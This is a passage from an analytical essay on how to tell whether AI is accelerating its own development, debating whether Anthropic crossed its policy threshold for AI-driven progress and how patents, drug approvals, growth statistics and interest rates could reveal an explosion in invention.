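Cotra's argument has three steps. First, models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods for using it. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that they would have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. That range follows if better methods had supplied between two thirds and half of the earlier progress. If they had supplied half, progress of 1 consists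 of 0.5 from computing power and 0.5 from methods. To reach 2 with computing power still at 0.5, methods must supply 1.5, which is three times as much.

Second, researchers have to run experiments to find better methods, and experiments use computing power. Cotra assumes a simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas) in which labour and experimental computing power are about equally important, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computing power, researchers would have to do nine times as much work to make discoveries three times as fast.

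This table applies both steps to several speed-ups, with methods supplying between two thirds and a half of the earlier progress:

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Better methods arrive | Researchers' work must rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast | 1.7 to 2 times |
| 1.7x | 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast | 4.2 to 5.8 times |
| 2x | 2.5 to 3 times as fast | 6.3 to 9 times |

Third, the easiest discoveries come first, so each new one takes more work than the last. After several months of faster progress, researchers need an even larger uplift to keep up the pace. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of roughly 10 times, though she says much more or much less is plausible. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would probably achieve less, since they would have to coordinate.

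Cotra notes that her figure of 10 times is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls. But METR gave those answers very little weight, and Cotra's figure isn't independent evidence, because she calculated it by assuming that AI had doubled the rate of progress. The match shows that the employees' answers are consistent with that assumption, whereas a reported gain of 1.5 times would have counted against it.

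Other estimates are lower, though most are older. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, all of his models implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. This was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. In the table, a twofold gain in researchers' work would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2x.

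Anthropic had also taken seriously a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if it meant that AI helped as much as having everyone do everything four times as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, a true fourfold gain would already make overall progress 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, before allowing for discoveries getting harder to make. So a 1.7x speed-up from AI by October would mean either that the doubters had underestimated how useful AI already was or that it became much more useful within a few months. The staff's own answers did double over that period.

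The company may also need less extra work for the same speed-up than Cotra assumes, if AI agents can choose experiments better or run them with less computing power. That would make the result easier to believe. The square-root rule is a convenient guess about how research works, and no one has measured it at Anthropic.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own line?

These numbers became the subject of a dispute because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on the risks of advanced AI, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's paraphrase of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets it when two things are true:

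- it observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research;
- this is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Declaring this threshold met has practical consequences. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

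In an August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought the report's public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had already written that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before research was fully automated.

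By early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch, says that Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded it and was still evaluating the data. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration right away. A few days later, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

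Whether she is right depends first on how to read "twice as fast". METR's overall estimate is about twice, which would be enough. The AECI estimate is 1.9x, just short, and its confidence interval includes both 1.5x and 2.8x. Anthropic could fairly say that this doesn't prove a doubling, but the threshold can be met without proof because it also counts a doubling that the company *expects*. A company whose models were improving at 1.9x and still accelerating could therefore meet it before measuring 2x.

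The baseline is less favourable to Cotra. Her paraphrase compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI was contributing much, while METR used the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If that period was unusually slow, as METR thought possible, an earlier period might give a higher baseline. But if AI was already contributing to research in 2025, the baseline period should end sooner, and the rate might be lower without AI's early help. Cotra's paraphrase gives no date for when AI's contribution became more than small, so someone would have to choose one.

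The second condition can be read in two ways. On the looser reading, total progress must double and AI must plausibly be the main reason. A total of 2x, with an estimated 80% of the speed-up due to AI, would meet that. On the stricter reading, AI alone must account for a doubling, so 1.7x from AI would not be enough. With AI's share still at 80%, the total would have to reach 2.25x if the contributions add, or about 2.4x if they multiply, for AI's part to reach 2x.

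The wording Cotra gives fits the first reading better. It requires the doubling to be "plausibly" due to AI and contrasts AI with other inputs, but it doesn't require subtracting the other inputs' share. So her conclusion seems reasonable if METR's round figure is right. Anthropic's caution also seems reasonable if it is waiting for a measured doubling, although its own prospectus suggests that the gap was small. The figures in its system cards, at least 1.5x and then about 1.7x, were below the threshold on either reading, unless Anthropic expected them to keep rising.

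McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood in relation to the policy. That analysis could clarify how Anthropic interprets the threshold. It would be more useful if it gave the baseline, the models included, and their dates, so that outsiders who disagreed could repeat the calculation.

### Does the speed-up keep going?

A doubling would not be enough to confirm predictions of an intelligence explosion, because they rely on a feedback loop like the one Karnofsky described. Cotra writes that if acceleration compounds in this way, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

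Whether the speedup compounds depends on how quickly discoveries get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI doubles the amount of research a company can do in a given time. If the next generation takes three times as much research as the last, it will take one and a half times as long to arrive, and progress will slow down even though AI is more helpful than ever. If it takes only one and a half times as much research, it will arrive in three quarters of the time. Were that pattern to continue, an endless series of generations would fit into four times the length of the first interval. That can't happen in practice, so a limit such as computing power for experiments or the time needed for training would have to interrupt the pattern, and people disagree about how far AI would get before then.

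METR saw no evidence of obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this conclusion, and that its understanding of such obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, the part that bears most directly on whether the loop will continue.

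The 1.9x figure doesn't show whether progress is still accelerating, because it is the slope of a single line through a whole year. Steady improvement at 1.9x would produce much the same figure as improvement that rose from 1.4x at the start of the year to 2.4x at the end. A judge would need separate slopes for at least two periods after October 2025, with enough models in each to tell a trend from one strong release. Growth in computing power would also have to stay steady, or the judge would need to subtract its effect. If AI's contribution is self-reinforcing, the later slope should be steeper than the earlier one, and the uplift that researchers get from AI should rise too.

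## What would count as an explosion in inventions?

Forecasters who expect AI to speed up its own development usually expect other inventions to follow, and a few have said how fast. In 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biology researcher, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's 2025 Forethought paper on "a century in a decade" covers all of technology. They ask the reader to imagine every development that people would otherwise expect by 2125 arriving within ten years, which they think is more likely than not once AI can do as much research as people can. If the century after 1925 had been compressed in the same way, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific would have come in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929.

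Both predictions come to about ten times the old rate. Amodei's ranges run from 50 years of progress in 10 (five times the old rate) to 100 years in 5 (twenty times), but he expects major discoveries to come at least ten times as often, so it is fair to judge his prediction by a tenfold increase. A judge would still need to know when to start measuring, which field to look at and how steady the rate has to be.

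Amodei's forecast starts from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. People have to agree on when that happened before they can judge the forecast. Forethought suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger point for an intelligence explosion, such as the moment when AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. That moment would be hard to date and would probably come well before Amodei's powerful AI, but two people could at least base a bet on it.

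A fair bet on an explosion in inventions has to name the field, because AI won't speed up every field equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest gains in subjects that people can advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science. They expect slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development, and they argue that a century's progress could arrive even if medicine made none. But there are no agreed weights for averaging across fields. If mathematics advanced at 19 times its old rate and medicine stayed the same, a judge who weighted the two equally would get an average speedup of ten times, although patients would notice no difference.

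The rate is also unlikely to jump to ten times the old level overnight. Suppose it starts at the old level and rises by about 44% a year. After five years, the rate would be about six times the old one, but the field would have made only 14 years' worth of progress. After ten years, it would have made a century's worth. Both predictions are about the total, so the claim to test is roughly that biology made ten times as much progress in the ten years after an agreed date as in an ordinary decade, and testing it still requires a unit of progress.

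### Papers, patents and measured progress

The usual candidates differ in how soon they would respond and how cheaply AI could inflate them. The delays in this table are rough.

| Count | Earliest sign | What AI could inflate cheaply | Usual delay after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Drafts posted online | Manuscripts, and citations between them | Weeks to a year or two |
| Patents | Applications | Applications for minor variations | About 18 months to publication, longer to approval |
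| Patents weighted by influence | Resemblance to the first later patents | Crowds of similar patents | Five years or more |
| Approved medicines | Applications to begin human trials | Candidate drugs that look plausible | Often a decade |
| Crop yields | Results from trial plots | Very little | Several years, with few harvests in each |
| Chip density | Prototypes | Very little | Several years |

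Patents look like an obvious way to count inventions, but they vary enormously in importance. Researchers often weight them by how many later patents cite them, which can produce odd results. In 2002 the US patent office granted a five-year-old a patent on a method of swinging on a swing. By 2018 it had 11 citations, some of them from patents on DNA-binding proteins, while Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had 10. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, give these examples and propose comparing the texts of patents instead. They score each patent with a ratio:

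importance = total similarity to later patents / total similarity to earlier patents

A patent that scores 30 for similarity to later patents and 10 for similarity to earlier ones has an importance of 3. Words count for more if they were rare before the patent appeared. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent on an electric motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later inventors used often. Kelly and colleagues call the top tenth of patents breakthroughs and count how many appear each year. They tested the method on about 250 famous patents, which ranked on average at the 74th percentile or slightly higher. That is fairly good, although the patents for Morse code and pasteurisation ranked in the bottom fifth.

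AI could inflate this measure too. Similarity to later patents is added up across those patents, so if companies used AI to file three times as many minor variations on an invention, its importance score would rise from 3 to 9 without anyone inventing anything better. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overrate fields where patenting has become more common, such as software. AI drafting might also spread new stock phrases, and the first patents to contain them could look as original as Tesla's. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) found that newer language models match human judgments of similarity much better than older word-weighting methods. Better models may reduce the errors caused by stock phrases, but an invention's score would still rise with the number of patents that really do imitate it.

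The measure is also slow. A judge using a five-year window could not fully score patents from 2030 without those filed in 2035, most of which patent offices would publish in 2036 and 2037.

Another approach is to measure the technology itself instead of documents. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) does this to separate research effort from its results. It treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper estimates that research productivity in chips has fallen by 7% a year (quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2020). NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017) lists medicine and major crop yields as other areas that need ever more spending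 to keep improving.

These results are a good reason not to count AI's effort as progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade to produce a century's progress, allowing for discoveries getting harder and researchers getting in one another's way.

A tenfold rate also requires very different gains in different technologies. If chip density normally doubles every two years, it would have to double about every ten weeks, growing roughly a quadrillion-fold in a decade. Physical limits would almost certainly prevent that, and Amodei himself mentions the number of transistors that fit on a square centimetre as a limit on what intelligence can do. If a crop's yield normally rises by 1.5% a year, ten times that rate would raise it by 16% a year and more than quadruple it in a decade, which the plant may not be capable of. Chips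 or crops could therefore fail the test because the technology was near its limit, even if AI was making ten times as many useful discoveries elsewhere. Passing the test would still be far more convincing than a rise in the number of papers, because AI can produce more papers without improving any technology.

### Approved medicines

Amodei's prediction includes medicine, and each year the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the novel drugs it has approved, meaning those with an active ingredient new to the country. According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), its main drug centre approved 46 in 2025 and averaged about 47 a year from 2016 to 2025, so ten times that rate would be about 470 a year.

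Suppose powerful AI arrives in January 2027, and biologists immediately start finding good drugs ten times as fast. On a fairly quick timetable, each drug then needs a year of laboratory and animal work, six years of human trials and a year of FDA review, so the extra drugs would start to reach patients in January 2035. The FDA would approve 47 drugs a year from 2027 to 2034 and 470 a year in 2035 and 2036, for a total of 1,316. That is only 2.8 times the usual 470 for a decade, even though discovery ran at ten times its old rate throughout.

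Amodei expects trials to get much faster. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Treatments and vaccines that work very well can be approved quickly, as the COVID-19 vaccines were after nine months. If every drug took one year from start to finish, the same calculation would give 4,277 approvals, or 9.1 times the usual number. The number of approvals therefore depends as much on the length of trials as on the rate of discovery. A shortage of patients could also limit approvals, particularly since half the novel drugs of 2025 were for rare diseases.

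An earlier sign would be a rise in applications to begin human trials, which would come in 2028 on the slower timetable. The FDA's drug centre received more than 3,000 in 2025, about as many as in other recent years. But AI may produce plausible candidates much more easily than good ones, so a jump in applications would mean little until doctors had seen how many of the drugs worked.

The 2026 figures for drug approvals could easily lead someone to announce an explosion too early. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 drugs by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025. Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), an unofficial tracker checked against the FDA's list, had 57 by 24 November, close to the 2018 record of 59. Nearly all of these drugs must have entered trials before today's AI models existed. Annual approvals have also risen sharply before, from 22 in 2016 to 59 in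 2018. An FDA spokesperson told PharmaCircle (2025) that a single year's total "can be misleading" and generally depends on how many applications the agency receives.

Faster reviews could cause another false alarm. The FDA is trying out vouchers that aim to cut its review from 10–12 months to one or two. If every drug got one, approvals would come about nine months sooner, and one year might bring 82 approvals instead of 47 before the number fell back. Laafon lists only two drugs approved with a voucher in 2026, so vouchers can't explain much of that year's rise.

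Even after the delay, the count would miss much of what Amodei predicted. A new contrast dye for scans and a drug that prevented Alzheimer's disease would each add one. The main list also leaves out the cell and gene therapies that another FDA centre approves. These include CAR-T, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer and which Amodei gives as an example of a major discovery. Including the other centre's approvals raises the 2025 total from 46 to 58. The FDA identifies 20 of the 46 as first in their class, meaning they work differently from existing treatments. Counting only those would be better than counting the whole list, though a drug can work in a new way without helping patients much.

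Death rates are closer to what patients care about. Amodei reports that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. If ten years of progress at that rate happened in one year, the death rate would fall by 18%, which would stand out in national statistics once the new treatments had spread. Amodei thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible, whereas a century at the present rate would bring a reduction of 87%. He also expects the human lifespan to double to about 150 years, but that is a poor test because nobody could reach that age within the decade.

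### Counting major discoveries

Amodei's argument depends more on laboratory discoveries. He thinks most progress in biology follows from a few broad ones, often new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He estimates that about one is made each year. He believes a lack of talent limits this rate, because the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

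A panel of biologists could list such discoveries every year, without waiting for drug trials. Even with so few events, a tenfold change would soon be visible. If major discoveries arrive at random and average one a year, about 8% of years will have three or more. If they average ten a year, only about 1% of years will have three or fewer.

The panel might have more trouble keeping its standards constant. If ten discoveries like CRISPR arrived in one year, the last few might no longer seem major. Forecasters could set a past discovery as the minimum, for example by asking whether a new tool is at least as useful as optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining light on it. But usefulness takes time to become clear, and Amodei points out that scientists have neglected some promising work for many years, so the panel would have to be free to add discoveries to earlier years'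 lists.

### From output to use

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors.

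Someone counting papers would add 722 in one day. A more careful judge would add only those with checked proofs, after confirming that the Lean statement meant the same as the manuscript's claim. Even a correct theorem may interest nobody, so the number that other mathematicians go on to use could be far smaller than either count, and finding out will take years. Mathematics is also one of the fields that MacAskill and Moorhouse expected to speed up most, so even 722 useful theorems would be little evidence of how fast medicine was moving.

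Software gives some idea of how far output can rise without a matching rise in use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Someone who measured invention by coding activity could therefore report a much larger increase than someone who counted releases.

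Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time to try new programs and a better program may replace an older one. But they are harder to inflate than code, at least while the people downloading the software are real. A judge should probably look at coding activity, releases and downloads together. If coding activity rises well before the other two, the delay may just be the time it takes to finish a product. If the gap remains years later, most of the extra code probably had little value.

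### How much of an invention must be AI's?

In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped. Anyone counting AI's inventions would still have to decide whether to include this one.

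Adding up the hours of work wouldn't settle how much AI contributed to an invention. If people spent four years on the research, Claude's share of the hours might be tiny even if it supplied the key idea. Realising that a bacterial defence system could edit genes took little labour compared with the decades of biology around it, but if an AI had suggested the idea in 1990, it might have brought CRISPR forward by twenty years. The test also can't require AI to do the laboratory work, because Amodei expects powerful AI to tell people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory does with graduate students.

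A more useful question may be how much later the invention would have come without AI. If the Copenhagen group would have reached the same result six months later, Claude saved six months. Experts could only estimate the delay, and they would disagree, but their estimates would be in the same unit as the predictions, which are about years of progress.

A judge may not have to divide the credit for each invention to test a forecast that the rate of invention will rise tenfold. If biologists went from one major discovery a year to ten, with little change in their numbers or budgets, AI would be the obvious explanation, though the judge would still need to rule out other causes, as when judging whether progress in AI itself has sped up. AI's share of the credit matters more at the start, when there are only a few disputed cases and the total has hardly moved. If any use of AI is enough, nearly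 every invention will soon qualify, just as nearly every invention now involves a computer. But a new cancer drug might never qualify if AI has to do everything alone, because doctors would still have to test it on patients.

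## Would economic statistics show the transition, and how soon?

Even many useful inventions change little until firms produce them and people use them. Statisticians already measure much of this production and use in economic growth figures, so growth is an obvious test of the last event in the chain, when the economy and daily life change. AI companies also can't inflate world output as easily as a count of papers.

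### Growth thresholds

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as an increase of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. Since 1900 the rate has been about 3%, according to Davidson. If output grows at a steady rate *g*, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Growth per year | Time to double |
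|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years |
| 9.1% | 8 years |
| 18.9% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41.4% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different test, which AI Impacts quotes in a study of historical precedents. It measures the pace of AI's takeoff, meaning its rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. The takeoff is slow in his sense if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Nobody can rule out a slow takeoff until output has doubled in one year. Christiano also expected output to double over eight years before it doubles over two, which would be an earlier sign.

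*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could develop gradually and still fail this test, because it might hardly affect the economy until just before it transformed it. A reply to the post defends the test with some arithmetic. Suppose AI can do any work that people do, people's output stays at 100, and AI's output triples every year:

| Year | AI's output | Total output | Growth |
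|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in what people produce would complete the doubling. But if AI's output grew tenfold every year, the economy would grow by only about 12% over four years and then double in the next year. Even in the slower case, AI adds only 2.4% in the first year, which a recession could hide, and growth passes Davidson's threshold three years later.

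A growth threshold also needs a minimum duration. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* points out that rapid automation could cause a short surge of explosive growth even if some tasks still required people. Output might double in two and a half years, then return to 3% growth. That would fulfill a prediction of 30% growth in at least one year, but not a prediction of 30% growth for a decade.

### Nordhaus's tests

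In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, final version 2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that might appear before growth took off. He used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply. He hoped his tests would provide a "running scoreboard".

Faster computers don't necessarily mean faster growth, because production also needs labour, energy and materials. In Nordhaus's model, the effect on growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If the elasticity between capital and labour is above one, firms respond to cheaper machines by buying so many more that capital's share of income rises. If it is below one, that share falls, and improvements in computing eventually add little to growth.

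A simple formula shows why the share is so important:

growth in output = *a* × growth in effective capital + (1 − *a*) × growth in labour

Here *a* is capital's share of income, and effective capital reflects both the number of machines and their quality. If effective capital grows by 10% a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4% when *a* is 0.4 but by 8% when *a* is 0.8. The larger output can pay for more machines, so capital grows faster. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, with an elasticity of 1.25 and machines improving by 10% a year, growth became too fast to fit on his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared, even though workers' share of income shrank, so a falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay.

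Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab has rerun some of Nordhaus's tests. The last column of this table gives the ratings from the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, as updated on 1 July 2026.

| Series | What it should do before a singularity | Finding with US data to about 2015 | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Be above one | About one, so ambiguous | Dropped as hard to measure |
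| Productivity growth | Rise | Lower than in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Approach 100% | Rising slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital relative to output | Rise faster and faster | Falling slowly | Dropped because it could go either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Approach 100% | Rising, though not for computers | One strong, two mild |
| Growth missing from official figures | Appear as faster productivity growth outside information technology | No sign of it | Dropped for lack of data |

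Nordhaus concluded that a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year, was not near. He projected that the two rising series would take about a century or more to reach the levels at which such growth might occur.

The Stanford researchers added indicators such as energy use and interest rates, for a total of 12. They used data up to 2019 to estimate how much each indicator would normally vary. They count a current value in the top 5% of that range as strong evidence of a transformation, and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. They rated two indicators as strong, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. If nothing had changed, two or three of the 12 might be rated strong or mild by chance, so a combined total of six looks high.

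However, the researchers centre the range on each series' level in 2010, so a series that was already rising can get a high rating just by continuing to rise. The two series with strong ratings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both continued long upward trends, which could have happened without AI. GDN Online attributes the decades-long fall in the labour share to weaker unions and to production moving overseas, with automation and perhaps AI contributing more recently.

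The labour share in US business outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That leaves 47% for capital and everything else. Nordhaus had projected that capital's share would rise by 0.47 percentage points a year and reach 80%, the level at which growth took off in his simulation, in about 2100. At that pace, it would now reach 80% in about 2096. The record low is therefore close to what he expected even without any effect from recent AI. His projection is still weak evidence about the future, because a linear projection can't show the acceleration he was looking for.

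A singularity might not need an elasticity above one either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which growth can eventually run away even if capital and labour start out as poor substitutes. More capital produces more data, which makes machines better at each task, and better machines make it worth building more capital. An elasticity near one today therefore doesn't rule out a singularity.

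### Why the figures may be late or silent

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms had been buying computers for years, but output per hour was growing slowly. One explanation is that a computer does little for a firm until people have written suitable software, learned to use it and reorganised their work around it. Growth eventually picked up, with a boom that began eight years after Solow's remark. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that US output grew by about 5% a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3%.

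Statisticians can also miss improvements that have already happened, because it is difficult to separate changes in price from changes in quality for a product like software. In November 2026, US statisticians raised their estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), software led the upward revision to investment, mainly because of new figures for software prices. New price figures can change the official growth rate without any change in the software that firms have.

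Free services are an even bigger problem. If a student stops paying a tutor $2,000 a year and uses a free chatbot instead, measured output falls by $2,000, at least until she spends the money on something else, even if she is learning more than before. Nordhaus looked for hidden gains by checking whether productivity had accelerated in industries that use information technology, and found no broad acceleration. This method could detect unmeasured improvements in the tools businesses use, but not the benefit to the student.

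Bottlenecks can also limit measured growth, because Amdahl's law applies to spending as well as to research. Suppose a family spends half its money on things that AI can make cheaper and half on things that it can't, such as land, and always wants the two in the same proportions. However cheap the first half becomes, the family can never afford more than twice as much of everything. Once those things are cheap, further improvements in what AI makes would barely raise the family's standard of living, or a measure of growth based on it. People might instead buy far more of the cheap things, in which case output could grow much faster. The outcome depends on how readily people substitute one kind of good for the other, which is the question Nordhaus asked about machines and labour.

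### Would the figures have caught the Industrial Revolution?

A growth test for transformative AI should at least detect the Industrial Revolution, since that is the usual standard of comparison. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in the 1960s that British income per person grew by about 1.6% a year between 1800 and 1830. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later revised this down to roughly 0.5% a year. Over those 30 years, the revision reduces the total rise in income per person from 61% to 16%.

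The change came partly from giving less weight to cotton and other industries that grew very fast but were a small part of the economy. An industry that makes up 5% of output and grows by 10% a year adds only half a percentage point to total growth. Most people in 1800 worked in trades that steam power had hardly affected.

Growth per person had been about 0.2% a year in the previous four decades, on the revised figures, so the increase was about 0.3 percentage points. A statistician in 1830 with perfect national accounts could easily have missed it. If harvests and wars made annual growth vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the average over 30 years would have a standard error of about 0.55 points, larger than the increase itself. Output figures for the cotton industry alone, however, would have shown her that something unusual was happening.

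The forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* includes a modern version of the problem. In this hypothetical, US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, and an observer accepts that a new era of growth may have begun only at the end of the second doubling. By then, growth has averaged more than 10% a year for seven years.

Historians seldom date an era from a single series of figures. For the end of the Middle Ages, they might use the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible in about 1455, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and Luther's theses in 1517. The average of these dates is about 1479, but the 64-year range is more informative because it shows that the era ended at different times in politics, technology and religion. A judge could date an AI transition in the same way. But historians pick their events in hindsight, whereas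 a forecaster has to commit to a list before knowing which events will matter. Someone in 1450 might have listed the fall of Constantinople but would hardly have thought to include anything like Luther's theses.

### Interest rates as an earlier signal

Financial markets might react to transformative AI years before growth does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect it should save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. If they expect AI to make them rich, they have less need to save, and if they expect it to kill them, they have little reason to. A standard approximation is

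*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *p*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *p* is the annual chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and no risk of extinction, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Even a 10% chance of explosive growth in a given year, with 2% growth otherwise, would raise the rate for that year to between 5% and 6%.

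When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They explained this by saying that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Because markets could be wrong, a judge can learn only so much from interest rates, which at best show what investors believe.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory, arguing that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth people expect. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will be worth less to people when they are richer. But if people expect AI to produce an expensive treatment that adds 20 healthy years to their lives, an extra dollar might be worth more to them in 2045 than it is today, so they would save more and interest rates could fall. Critics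 also doubt that people who feared extinction would borrow and spend, since some might save for the outcomes in which they survive.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise. In its model, households with more wealth when AI arrives control more AI labour, so they compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In the main scenarios, that competition alone raises interest rates on one-year loans to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Rates that high would be hard to overlook, but a smaller rise could have many causes.

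The Stanford researchers rated real interest rates as neutral evidence in June 2026 and as mild evidence in July, using yields on ten-year, inflation-protected US government bonds. They described rates in both months as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range. In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said the recent surge in bond yields made it urgent to cut government deficits and debts, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). Heavy government borrowing can raise real rates whatever investors think of AI, and so can borrowing to build data centres, even if they turn out to be a waste of money. A rise in very long-term real rates would be more persuasive if it repeatedly followed news about AI rather than news about budgets or inflation.

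### Growth in 2026

The IMF expects world economic growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, then rise to 3.4% in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). War and high oil prices explain some of the slowdown, and AI investment has offset part of their effect. But no plausible correction would bring the 3.1% figure close to 30%.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, its fastest in three years, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). At that rate, the economy would take more than 16 years to double, and one quarter's growth is a poor guide to growth over the next few years. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP*, cites an estimate of 2.9% for the current quarter.

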